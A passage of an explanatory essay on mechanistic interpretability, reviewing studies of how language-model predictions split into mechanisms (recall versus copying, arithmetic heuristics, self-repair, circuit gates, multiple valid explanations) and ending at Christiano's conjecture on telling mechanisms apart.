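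Suppose restoring a middle-layer activation recovers 60% of the lost probability on exact-recall prompts and 5% on the others, while restoring a late-layer activation recovers 10% and 20%. If one third of the prompts are exact-recall, the average recovery is 23% for the middle layers and 17% for the late layers. The middle layers have the higher average even though they matter less than the late layers on two thirds of the prompts, and no prompt has a middle-layer value near 23%.

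A second experiment may show the same effect in published results. Mor Geva and colleagues had blocked the flow of information from the subject's tokens to the last token of the prompt and found that the probability of the answer dropped by 60%. In the new datasets, the drop was 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. Saynova and colleagues suspect that the earlier figure averaged over exact recall and guesswork, but they don't claim to have proved that any earlier result came from a mixture. The exact-recall examples strengthen Meng's hypothesis about where facts are stored, but the results cast doubt on the assumption that it covers every correct answer.

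The four scenarios don't overlap because of how Saynova and colleagues built the datasets. They kept prompts with a detected cue out of the exact-recall set and used only invented people for heuristic recall. A prompt about a famous Swede with a Swedish-sounding name would probably be in neither set, so the study can't show how often recall and a heuristic support the same answer.

Single instances are also hard to assign. Given the causal-tracing results for one prompt, a small neural network picked the labeled scenario 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% for guessing. But the labels came from the three tests, which Saynova and colleagues say are meant to collect good examples, not to classify every prompt. They also acknowledge that their filters miss some heuristics.

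### Routes that add up

Within exact recall, several parts of the model may contribute to the answer. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mostly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each part's output raises the logit of each possible next token. This works because the step from the residual stream to the logits is approximately linear. They also split each attention head's contribution according to the tokens it copied from.

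They found four routes to the answer:

- **Subject heads** copy from "Colosseum" and raise the logits of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- **Relation heads** copy from "country of" and raise many countries, whatever the subject is.
- **Mixed heads** copy from both places and do some of each.
- **MLP layers** at the end of the prompt raise many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

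Italy ranks first because both the subject and the relation raise its score. Albania's second place and Rome's third fit this account. Subject heads also act when they don't help answer the prompt. The head that raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan does so even when the prompt asks which country he is from.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant bias subtracts 1.5. The logit is 0.5 for 12, so the model answers "true", and −0.5 for 9, so it answers "false".

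In this example the contributions add up in the logits but not in the answer. On 12, removing either circuit changes "true" to "false", so each has a removal effect of 1, as in the circuit "A and B". It is correct to describe the logits as the sum of two equal contributions and a bias, and also correct to describe the answer as depending on two mechanisms that are each necessary.

The routes in Pythia overlap, with several contributing to the same prediction. Direct logit attribution gives numbers for a single prompt, but Chughtai and colleagues label heads using averages. They call a head a subject head for a given relation if its average contribution from the subject's tokens is more than ten times that from the relation's tokens. They describe such boundaries as somewhat arbitrary and do not try to measure how important each route is. Their dataset had only 106 prompts covering ten relations,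 though they found the same three types of head in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

Arithmetic involves far more mechanisms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models add and subtract neither by following an algorithm nor by remembering examples. They worked mainly with Llama3-8B and found similar results in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

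When a language model computes "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to simple patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron is too imprecise to give the answer alone, but together they can single it out. For example, if a second neuron raised the logits of even numbers, only 16 of the 31 numbers from 150 to 180 would get both boosts.

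About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of these neurons into types of heuristic by comparing the inputs that activated each neuron with the inputs a given rule should apply to. A neuron counted as following a rule if the two sets overlapped by more than 60%, and one neuron could follow several rules.

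In the first of two tests of this explanation, removing all the neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on the prompts that heuristic should apply to by 29% on average, from 95%. Accuracy did not fall further, partly because some neurons don't respond to prompts that fit their rule and partly because other heuristics still favoured the right answer.

The other test came closer to explaining single instances. For each prompt, the researchers used the two numbers and the correct result to list the heuristics that should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined. The list of applicable heuristics therefore predicts which parts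 the model needs for a given prompt, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes.

The number of mechanisms present, which we counted in the disjoint case, also isn't a reliable guide to whether the answer will be right. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons raised the logit of the correct answer slightly less in total.

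Nikankin and colleagues note that people defined the heuristic types, so the model's own divisions may differ. The models they studied also treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that handles each digit separately might do arithmetic differently.

### One skill or several?

If some predictions depend on one mechanism and others on many, it matters how common each kind is. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses two terms from genetics, calling a prediction monogenic if it relies on a single learned skill and polygenic if it relies on several. A skill here could be a stored fact or a small algorithm that the network has either learned or not learned.

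Their mathematical model assumes that all predictions are monogenic. The share of tokens that depend on skill k is p_k, and the shares fall off as a power law, so that p_k is proportional to k^−(α+1) for some positive number α. A token costs the model an average loss of b before it learns the relevant skill and a after it. A model that has learned the n most common skills then has an average loss of

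L_n = a(p_1 + … + p_n) + b(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

Suppose three skills cover 50%, 30% and 20% of tokens, and learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from 4 bits to 1. A model with the two most common skills has an average loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 bits. The terms can be added because each token belongs to exactly one skill, which is Christiano's disjoint case applied to learning.

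Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure, made up of 500 subtasks with exactly one active in each input. Small networks learned the common subtasks first and tended to learn each one abruptly. The average loss still fell smoothly because it combined these sudden improvements, so the separate mechanisms were again not visible in the average.

Natural text looked different. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of increasing size, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (excluding embeddings), on about ten million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one size, as a monogenic prediction should. On most it improved at several sizes, which suggests that they are polygenic. But this reading assumes that skills come in discrete units. The researchers concede that learning may be smooth and that, with only one training run for each size, some of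 the sudden drops may be noise.

They also tried to group individual predictions by mechanism. The gradient for a token shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, so two predictions that use the same part of the network should have similar gradients. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly with more than 90% probability, compared their gradients in pairs, and sorted the tokens into 400 clusters.

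Most of the clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually for a coherent reason, but one contained cases where the model continued a numerical sequence, predicting various numbers. If the theory is right, cluster sizes should follow a power law with a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but only weak evidence for it.

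This method assigns every instance to a group, but only by assuming that each prediction relies on one skill. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption probably unrealistic, and their own comparison of model sizes contradicts it for most tokens. They also had no principled way to choose the number of clusters, so it is still unclear which mechanisms to list. The clusters contain examples of what the model can do but don't explain how it does it.

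### Routes that compete

Two mechanisms can also favour different answers to the same prompt. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Recalling the stored fact leads to "Apple", and copying from the prompt leads to "Google". The researchers used 10,000 such prompts, based only on facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement.

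In GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, the false answer "Google" won in 96% of cases. The logits of both the false and the correct answer rose from layer to layer, to around 15 at the end, so the model did not switch off either mechanism. The two logits began to diverge after the fifth layer, mainly because a few attention heads copied the false answer.

Two other heads favoured the fact. Unexpectedly, they gave most of their attention weight to the word "Google" in the prompt and lowered its logit, but did little to raise the logit of "Apple". Together they accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution against the copied answer. When Ortu and colleagues removed both, the share of factual answers dropped from 4.13% to 0.65%.

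The researchers then multiplied the weight that each of these heads gave to the copied word by 5. This changed just two of the 33,264 attention weights in the model but raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three weights raised it from 30% to 50%. (They chose the factor of 5 because it produced the most factual answers among the values they tried.)

The prompts make it easy to tell which mechanism won on a single instance, because recall and copying lead to different words. If the added statement had said that Apple developed the iPhone, both would have led to "Apple", and we couldn't have told from the output which one was responsible. Even with the false statement, the output only partly shows what happened inside the model. When GPT-2 small answers "Apple", recall supplied the word, but in most of these cases the model would have answered differently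 without the two heads that suppress copying.

The strength of each mechanism also depends on how similar the true and false answers are in meaning. The models gave the true answer more often when the two were similar, and Pythia-6.9B gave it in nearly 45% of cases for the most similar pairs. Any fixed split between recall and copying would therefore hold only for a particular set of prompts, as the mechanism probabilities p_k do.

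### Results from 2025

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) later studied a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They looked for interpretable features in the model's activations and traced how these features interact to produce an output. In one example, the model answers that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, and the researchers could observe and manipulate an intermediate step that represents Texas. This is evidence about a single prediction, which averages over many prompts do not provide. It does not by itself rule out a second route, since the model could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

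Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model processes languages using some circuits specific to one language and others shared between languages. The shared circuits were more prominent than in a smaller, less capable model. How much each kind contributes may therefore change as models improve, so results from GPT-2 or Pythia may not carry over to the models people use today.

A model may also use different mechanisms for different parts of one answer. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) described a one-layer transformer that splits addition into a separate stream for each digit and uses different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in a memory task.

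A transformer with 2.42 million parameters was trained to predict sequences of points in five-dimensional space. In each sequence, a fixed matrix U moves the point at every step, so that x_(i+1) = U x_i, and the model has to work out the movement from the points it has seen. The input mixes segments from several sequences, with a label before each segment to identify its sequence. When a label reappears, the model should continue that sequence from where it stopped.

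Daniels and colleagues considered two explanations of how the model does this. In label-based recall, it uses the label to look up the right sequence. In observation-based recall, it ignores the label, compares the newest point with the sequences it has seen and continues the one that fits. Three tests with unusual inputs showed that neither explanation is sufficient:

- **Wrong label.** The researchers replaced the label with that of another sequence. Late in training, the error on the first point after the label rose sharply, whereas with the correct label it falls. The errors on the second and later points hardly changed, so for those the model was relying on the points themselves.
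- **Uninformative point.** They arranged the sequences so that all of them would continue with the same point. Only the label could now identify the sequence when the model had to predict the second point. The error there was close to 1, compared with about 0.01 normally, although the label contained all the information needed.
- **Unknown label.** They put a label that had not yet appeared in front of the continuation of an old sequence. For most of training, the model ignored the label from the second point on and continued the old sequence correctly. After about 30 million training examples its errors suddenly rose, as if it had begun to treat the sequence as new. The label can therefore affect later points too.

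A fourth test put a familiar label in front of a new sequence, and the model treated the sequence as new from the second point on.

Daniels and colleagues tested whether the two predictions depend on different parts of the network by removing as many of its connections as they could while keeping one prediction accurate.

| | Connections | Squared error on the first point | Squared error on the second point |
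|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Circuit for the first point | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Circuit for the second point | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two circuits had no connections in common, and each did badly at the other's prediction. They are the closest to disjoint mechanisms in any of these studies, and the position of a point after the label is a good guide to which circuit produced the prediction. However, this evidence comes from a single arrangement of five sequences and from an earlier training run than the one used for the tests above. The unknown-label test also showed that the circuits are not completely separate.

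The model learned to predict the second point well before it learned to predict the first. Daniels and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with published training checkpoints. They gave it two examples of English-to-Spanish translation marked only with "X:" and "Y:", and a new phrase to translate. Its accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped after about 50,000 training steps, while its accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. The gap disappeared when they used the labels "English:" and "Spanish:" instead, so the model could already start a translation but could not yet tell from the "X:" and "Y:" examples that it was supposed to. The evidence for two mechanisms in OLMo is this difference in timing, rather than the identification of two separate circuits.

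## Why do the contributions of mechanisms fail to add up?

Chughtai and colleagues could add up the contributions of the routes to "Italy" because they measured each route's direct effect on the logits. The contributions no longer add up if we ask instead how much each route raised the probability of "Italy", or what the model would have answered without that route. Some of these failures come from the measurement method and disappear with a better one. Others come from the network itself, and any division into mechanisms has to allow for them.

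### Probabilities flatten out

Suppose a model is choosing between "yes" and a single rival, and two mechanisms each add 4 to the logit for "yes".

| Active mechanisms | Lead of "yes" in logits | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| One | 4 | 0.982 |
| Both | 8 | 0.9997 |

Each mechanism supplied half of the lead, but removing either one lowers the probability by only 0.018. The two removal effects sum to 0.035, while the mechanisms together raised the probability by 0.4997. The effects don't add up because the network adds two numbers and the softmax function flattens out as the probability approaches 1. The result resembles the circuit "A or B" on x = 15, where either part was enough, although this network has no or-gate.

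With two rival answers, mechanisms whose effects add in the logits can look like "A and B" in the probability. Suppose "yes" and both rivals start with equal logits, and each mechanism lowers the logit of a different rival by 4. The probability of "yes" is 0.333 with neither mechanism, 0.495 with one and 0.965 with both. Removing either one when both are present lowers the probability by 0.469. These drops sum to 0.938, although the mechanisms together raise the probability by only 0.631.

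The remedy is to measure the difference between the logits of two particular tokens. In the first example, each mechanism then gets 4 and the total is 8. In the second, a mechanism gets 4 or 0 depending on which rival token the analyst chooses. The mechanisms that put Italy's logit above Albania's may therefore differ from those that put it above Rome's.

Measuring contributions in probabilities works well enough when the effects are small. If two mechanisms each add 0.2 to the log-odds, starting from a probability of 0.5, the effects of removing each one alone sum to within 1% of the effect of removing both.

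### Normalisation

The logits are not quite a plain sum either, because a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's overall size before computing them. Every component adds to the stream, so the factor applied to one component's contribution depends on all the others.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out what this does to ablation. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. Let S be the scaling factor in the normal run and S′ the factor after ablating the head. If no later component reacts, the new logit is S/S′ times the sum of the old logit and the change in direct effect, so

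change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose we remove a head that contributed 0.5 to a logit of 15, and S/S′, the ratio of the old scaling factor to the new one, is 1.02. Rescaling the old logit adds 0.30, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. At a ratio of 1.04, the logit would rise by 0.08 even though the head's contribution was positive. The ratio tends to be above 1 because components often point in similar directions, so removing one shrinks the residual stream. Dividing by the smaller scaling factor then enlarges everything that is left.

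Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 100% when they used zeros. They also replaced the output of a head in the last layer with zeros, where only the normalisation can change in response. This sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, although the head had contributed to it.

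The division is a real part of the network, but the size of the distortion depends partly on the choice of replacement. A simple remedy is to keep the scaling factor at its value from the normal run, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did in *The Hydra Effect*. Each layer's effect on the logits is then linear, so the contributions add up exactly on a given instance. They describe what each component wrote in the normal run, but they don't predict what the model would do without that component.

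### Components that compensate

Later components often change their output when researchers remove an earlier one. Kevin Wang and colleagues first described this in GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they ablated heads that supply the name, backup heads made up for part of the lost contribution.

McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a model with 7 billion parameters, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared each layer's direct effect on the most probable next token with the effect of ablating the layer. For most layers and prompts, ablation had the smaller effect, although it should have the larger one because it also removes information that later layers may need.

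They then ablated one attention layer at a time and measured the direct effect of every other layer again. In one example, after they ablated layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the same token's score much more than before. Most other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLP layers had been lowering the token's score, and they now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, although the compensation is only partial. The model's developers had not used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts can't explain the effect.

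Rushing and Nanda tested whether this also happens with single heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

If a head contributed 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Self-repair has been found in models of several families and sizes, mostly for heads in later layers. Normalisation may account for about 30% of the effect. Another part comes from a small set of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and stop doing so once the head is removed. These neurons vary from prompt to prompt.

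Averages are misleading because self-repair varied widely between tokens, even for a single head. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the effect of ablation. An analyst therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation effect by a fixed number.

When we assign responsibility on one instance, the compensation is a side effect of the experiment, because the backup heads did not compensate during the normal run. We can prevent it as in the bottle example, by holding the later components at their recorded activations. But a developer who wants to delete a mechanism permanently needs to know about the backups, so ordinary ablation is the relevant test.

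Some compensation happens in the normal run too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and in some cases as low as −0.4. Two random vectors with as many dimensions as those in Llama 3.1 8B would almost never have a similarity below −0.1. The contributions of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively related.

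To test whether the second layer was reacting to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input. The second layer's opposition grew roughly linearly as they raised the contribution from zero to double its normal strength. When they removed the contribution, the second layer sometimes wrote in the direction of what was missing. This resembles self-repair, though they caution that it may have a different cause.

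The second layer can cancel some parts of what the first layer wrote and strengthen others. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how it responds to a small push in each of the fifty directions that matter most in the first layer's contribution. In pairs of layers that oppose each other, many responses were close to −1, which cancels the push almost completely, and others were around 0.5, which strengthens it. These directions cover only a little over 15% of the variance in the first layer's contribution. One interpretation is that a layer writes several candidates and the next layer, with more context, deletes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, the candidates might be hundreds, thousands and millions. Patrawala and colleagues have not tested this directly.

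Suppose one layer adds 3 to a logit and the next subtracts 2 in response. The contributions still sum correctly to 1, but 3 is too high a measure of the first layer's effect, because removing that layer would also remove most of the correction and the logit would fall by only about 1. The best remedy here is to treat the two layers as one mechanism with a contribution of 1. Patrawala and colleagues found no such opposition between layers in GPT-2, which many earlier studies of mechanisms used, so analysts may need this remedy more often in newer models.

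### Gates that circuit searches miss

To find a mechanism, researchers often search for a small circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the places where connections meet as AND, OR or ADDER gates. An ADDER gate sums its inputs.

Noising and denoising are two ways to test a connection. Noising ablates a signal in the normal run by replacing it with one from an altered prompt. Denoising runs the altered prompt and restores one normal signal, much like causal tracing. For the sentence about Mary and John, the altered prompt might have Alice giving the drink.

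| Gate with two inputs | Noising one input | Denoising one input | Tests that find both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Output lost | No change | Noising |
| OR | No change | Output restored | Denoising |
| ADDER | Part of the output lost | Part of the output restored | Both |

Most search methods rely on noising, so they handle OR gates badly. One common method tests connections one by one and permanently deletes those that seem unimportant. It deletes the first input to an OR gate, because the second is still there, and then keeps the second, because it has become essential. The order of testing therefore determines which input is kept. A faster method estimates the effects of all connections at once, each with the others intact, so it misses both inputs. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer they built with known gates.

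Their remedy is to run two searches, one with noising and one with denoising. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. This works only if the two searches return circuits of similar size. If one circuit is much larger, the method mistakes many ADDER connections for AND or OR connections.

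Chen and colleagues checked the labels in GPT-2 small by removing either one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. We can turn this into a test of whether any two mechanisms add up:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing the first − effect of removing the second.

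The interaction is 1 for "A or B" with both parts active, −1 for "A and B" and 0 for a sum. If the interaction is small compared with the separate effects, those effects can safely be added, at least for that pair and that input. Whether effects add also depends on the scale used to measure them. Chen and colleagues measured damage with the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart. For small changes it grows with the square of the change in logits, so removing two equal, purely additive contributions to the same logit does about four times the damage of removing one. Their experiment can distinguish the three types of gate, but it can't show that the ADDER gates add exactly.

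ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which is encouraging for dividing a prediction by addition. The OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, as backups would, and the AND gates joined components with different functions. But the share of each type depended heavily on the search method. One method found roughly equal numbers of all three, while another found far more ADDER connections, so we can't tell from these results how much of GPT-2 is additive.

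Circuits from the combined search varied less between runs, and removing them did more damage, as expected if they contain both inputs to each OR gate. But they did not reproduce the model's behaviour noticeably better than circuits from noising alone. A circuit with only one input to each OR gate can reproduce the output while omitting half of the mechanisms that were active.

### Mechanisms that meet in the same neurons

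Even if the parts of a network's weights add up exactly, their effects may not. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces called subcomponents, of which only a few should be necessary on any input. Two subcomponents can still feed the same neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 unless its total input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. If two subcomponents each supply 0.8, neither activates the neuron alone, but together they produce an output of 0.6, which can only be attributed to the pair.

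In the worst case, every subcomponent in a layer would interact this way with every other, and the list of mechanisms would be of little use. Bushnaq and colleagues expect less interaction than this on theoretical grounds. If one circuit looks up which city the Eiffel Tower is in and another adds months, interactions between them would produce wrong answers, so training should prevent such interactions.

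To check this, they estimated the interaction between subcomponents c and c′ as

I(c, c′) = overlap in weights × overlap in activity.

The first factor is large if c′ feeds the same neurons as c with sizeable weights. The second is large if both are needed, with large activations, on the same tokens. Both factors are measured relative to c, so the interaction of c with itself is 1. For example, suppose c feeds two neurons with weight 1 each, and c′ feeds only the second, with weight 0.5. Each is active on two tokens, equally strongly, and they have one token in common. Then I(c, c′) is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, while I(c′, c) is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so c affects c′ much more than c′ affects c.

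Most of the values Bushnaq and colleagues found were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones occurred within groups of related subcomponents, or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. If this pattern holds, the remedy is to treat each group as one mechanism and study the few widely interacting subcomponents separately. One of the model's four layers had especially many interactions, perhaps because the method had split that layer badly. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude, and it doesn't account for how much an interaction affects the model's output.

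They also used the subcomponents to draw attribution graphs, which show how strongly each one influenced later ones on a given prompt, but not the function behind that influence. In the example above, a graph could show that both subcomponents influenced the neuron, but not that the neuron needed both. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their explanations as incomplete because nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone.

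Their graphs rely on gradients, which introduce a separate error because they measure the effect of a tiny change. In the example with a lead of 8 logits, the probability there changes by about 0.00034 per logit. Multiplying by 8 gives a predicted drop of 0.0027 for removing the whole lead, but the real drop is 0.4997. Attention heads also use a softmax to weight the tokens they copy from, so gradients systematically underestimate influences that pass through a head with almost all its attention on one token. These errors come from the method, and a researcher can correct them by ablating the links that matter most to the explanation.

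Many tiny interactions can also add up to a large effect. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to ablate only the subcomponents that their method rated as unnecessary. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, a drastic change in the output. These subcomponents therefore do have some effect, although only a very particular combination of ablations reveals it. Bushnaq and colleagues think that leaving them out of the explanation is usually worth the loss in accuracy because it makes the explanation much shorter.

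### Several valid divisions

So far we have assumed that there is one correct list of mechanisms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two layers of three neurons each.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. An average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit were consistent with the neurons' activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that behaves like it when they swap activations between inputs. They tried only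 two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each. Most of these explanations contradict one another.

Two ways of splitting the same function into mechanisms may both pass every test and still assign credit differently. For example, we can write XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". An analyst who finds the first version in the network will report that the same pair of gates produces every 1. An analyst who finds the second will report two disjoint mechanisms, each responsible for half of the 1s.

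Widening the networks' layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These are undercounts because the researchers skipped the larger circuits to save time. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

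Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since many are about equally simple. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That standard may be enough for editing a model, but not for attribution if two acceptable explanations credit the same output to different mechanisms.

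The networks were tiny and the tasks artificial, so the counts are weak evidence about language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why. The 2026 parameter method of Bushnaq and colleagues uses a stricter test. Méloux's circuits had to work with everything else removed, whereas the subcomponents it identifies as needed on an input have to work whichever of the others are present. Some of the 85 XOR circuits would probably fail that test, because restoring a few of the deleted neurons could spoil the result. Bushnaq and colleagues say that whether larger networks have true mechanisms at all is partly a philosophical question.

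### How finely to divide

Even with a single correct account of the computation, the analyst has to decide whether to report one mechanism or a thousand variants of it. Splitting a mechanism that doesn't overlap with others only divides its own credit, but splitting one that does can also change the credit the others get, as with the two copies of B in the or-circuit.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which we invent a separate set of weights for each input, chosen so that the network gives its usual output on that input. Each prediction would then have one mechanism, with responsibility 1, and the contributions would add up exactly. But this is only a lookup table, which we could build without looking inside the network, and it would be useless for new inputs.

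The stricter test rules this out. If one input needs the set of components S_1 and another needs S_2, a network with both sets switched on should still give the right output on both inputs. The invented weights would interfere with one another and fail the test. Real shared mechanisms pass it, so explanations of single predictions can be combined into an explanation of a whole type of behaviour.

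It is unclear how strict the test should be. A test that is too lenient can pass something like the lookup table, but one that is too strict rejects sensible divisions because of small interactions between idle parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring only that the division survive the ablations researchers are likely to perform. The number of mechanisms also depends on a setting that controls how readily their method groups subcomponents together, and they say they didn't tune it carefully.

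They propose that a future version could offer several levels of detail. A short description of a prediction would list only the most important subcomponents, and longer ones would add more until they reproduced the output completely. An analyst could then state the level of detail when assigning responsibility, for example three mechanisms that reproduce most of the model's output or forty that reproduce nearly all of it.

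### The part that nobody has explained

Most methods for listing mechanisms leave something off the list. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's contribution c as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Patrawala and colleagues write this as

c = β_1 v_1 + β_2 v_2 + … + β_k v_k + e,

where the v's are the directions, called features, the β's are their strengths on this input, and k is usually below 500. The equation always balances, because e is simply whatever the features fail to capture.

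The error e can affect the output too. Suppose a layer gives "yes" a lead of 4 logits, of which the features account for 3 and the error for 1. It is safest to report a quarter of the lead as unexplained. Scaling the features up to cover the whole lead would attribute the effect of unknown mechanisms to them. If the error is much smaller than the differences between the features' contributions, it won't change their ranking, and we can ignore it.

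Methods that decompose a model's parameters also leave a remainder. Bushnaq and colleagues found subcomponents that do not sum exactly to the original weights, so they added another component equal to the difference. Researchers can ablate this component like any other.

A decomposition with a small error can still list the wrong mechanisms. Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, reconstruct activations more accurately than sparse autoencoders, according to work that Patrawala and colleagues cite. But transcoders replace part of the network with a much wider layer, often with a different kind of nonlinearity. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that such a replacement can perform computations that the original network could not, so it may produce the same output in a different way. Sparse autoencoders have a related weakness, because one trained on a single layer can't distinguish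 lasting features from those the next layer will cancel. Patrawala and colleagues think this may help explain an earlier result in which a language model rated more than half of the active features as irrelevant to the text or only vaguely related to it.

A low average error can also hide rare mechanisms. If the features account for 95% of a behaviour, a mechanism with an average share of 3.4%, like wording in the question-answering example, could lie entirely in the remaining 5%. The error would then be the whole explanation for the instances that wording produced. Christiano's rule can only drop or keep mechanisms on the list, so an analyst who wants to catch unusual predictions should measure the error on each instance and investigate when it is large.

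## Could two different mechanisms be impossible to tell apart?

Even with a complete and correct list of mechanisms, an analyst still has to find out which one was at work on a given instance. So far this has been easy whenever the list was clear. We could check whether part A of the or-circuit was active, or look at a point's position after its label. But for some pairs of mechanisms, the check might take longer than any computer could manage. One of the two would then be fully responsible for the output, but nobody could work out which.

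### Christiano's conjecture

In December 2022, Christiano wrote that ARC's plans at the time assumed that if two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can each make a function output 1, there should be an efficient program, called a discriminator, that determines which of them did so on any particular input. In complexity theory, a program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetectable sensor tampering.

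Christiano offered two reasons to believe the conjecture, though he gave neither much weight. It would be strange if a hidden structure affected a circuit's output but could not be detected, and he did not know of any function that had two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known way to tell them apart.

Many mathematical calculations depend on a structure that their results don't show. Suppose we want to know whether ten workers can each take a different one of ten jobs, given what each is qualified for. We can fill a 10 × 10 table with random numbers wherever a worker is qualified for a job and zeros elsewhere, then compute its determinant. If the determinant isn't 0, a full assignment exists, but its value doesn't show which worker should take which job.

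The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence too. Because "distinct mechanisms" has no precise definition, anyone who found a possible counterexample could redefine the term so that the case no longer involved two mechanisms. The conjecture also covers every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and dynamical systems as well as neural networks. Christiano thought a claim that broad was probably false.

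His other reason for doubt was that people might find a mechanism long before they find the discriminator. His example comes from prime numbers.

### Primes and Carmichael numbers

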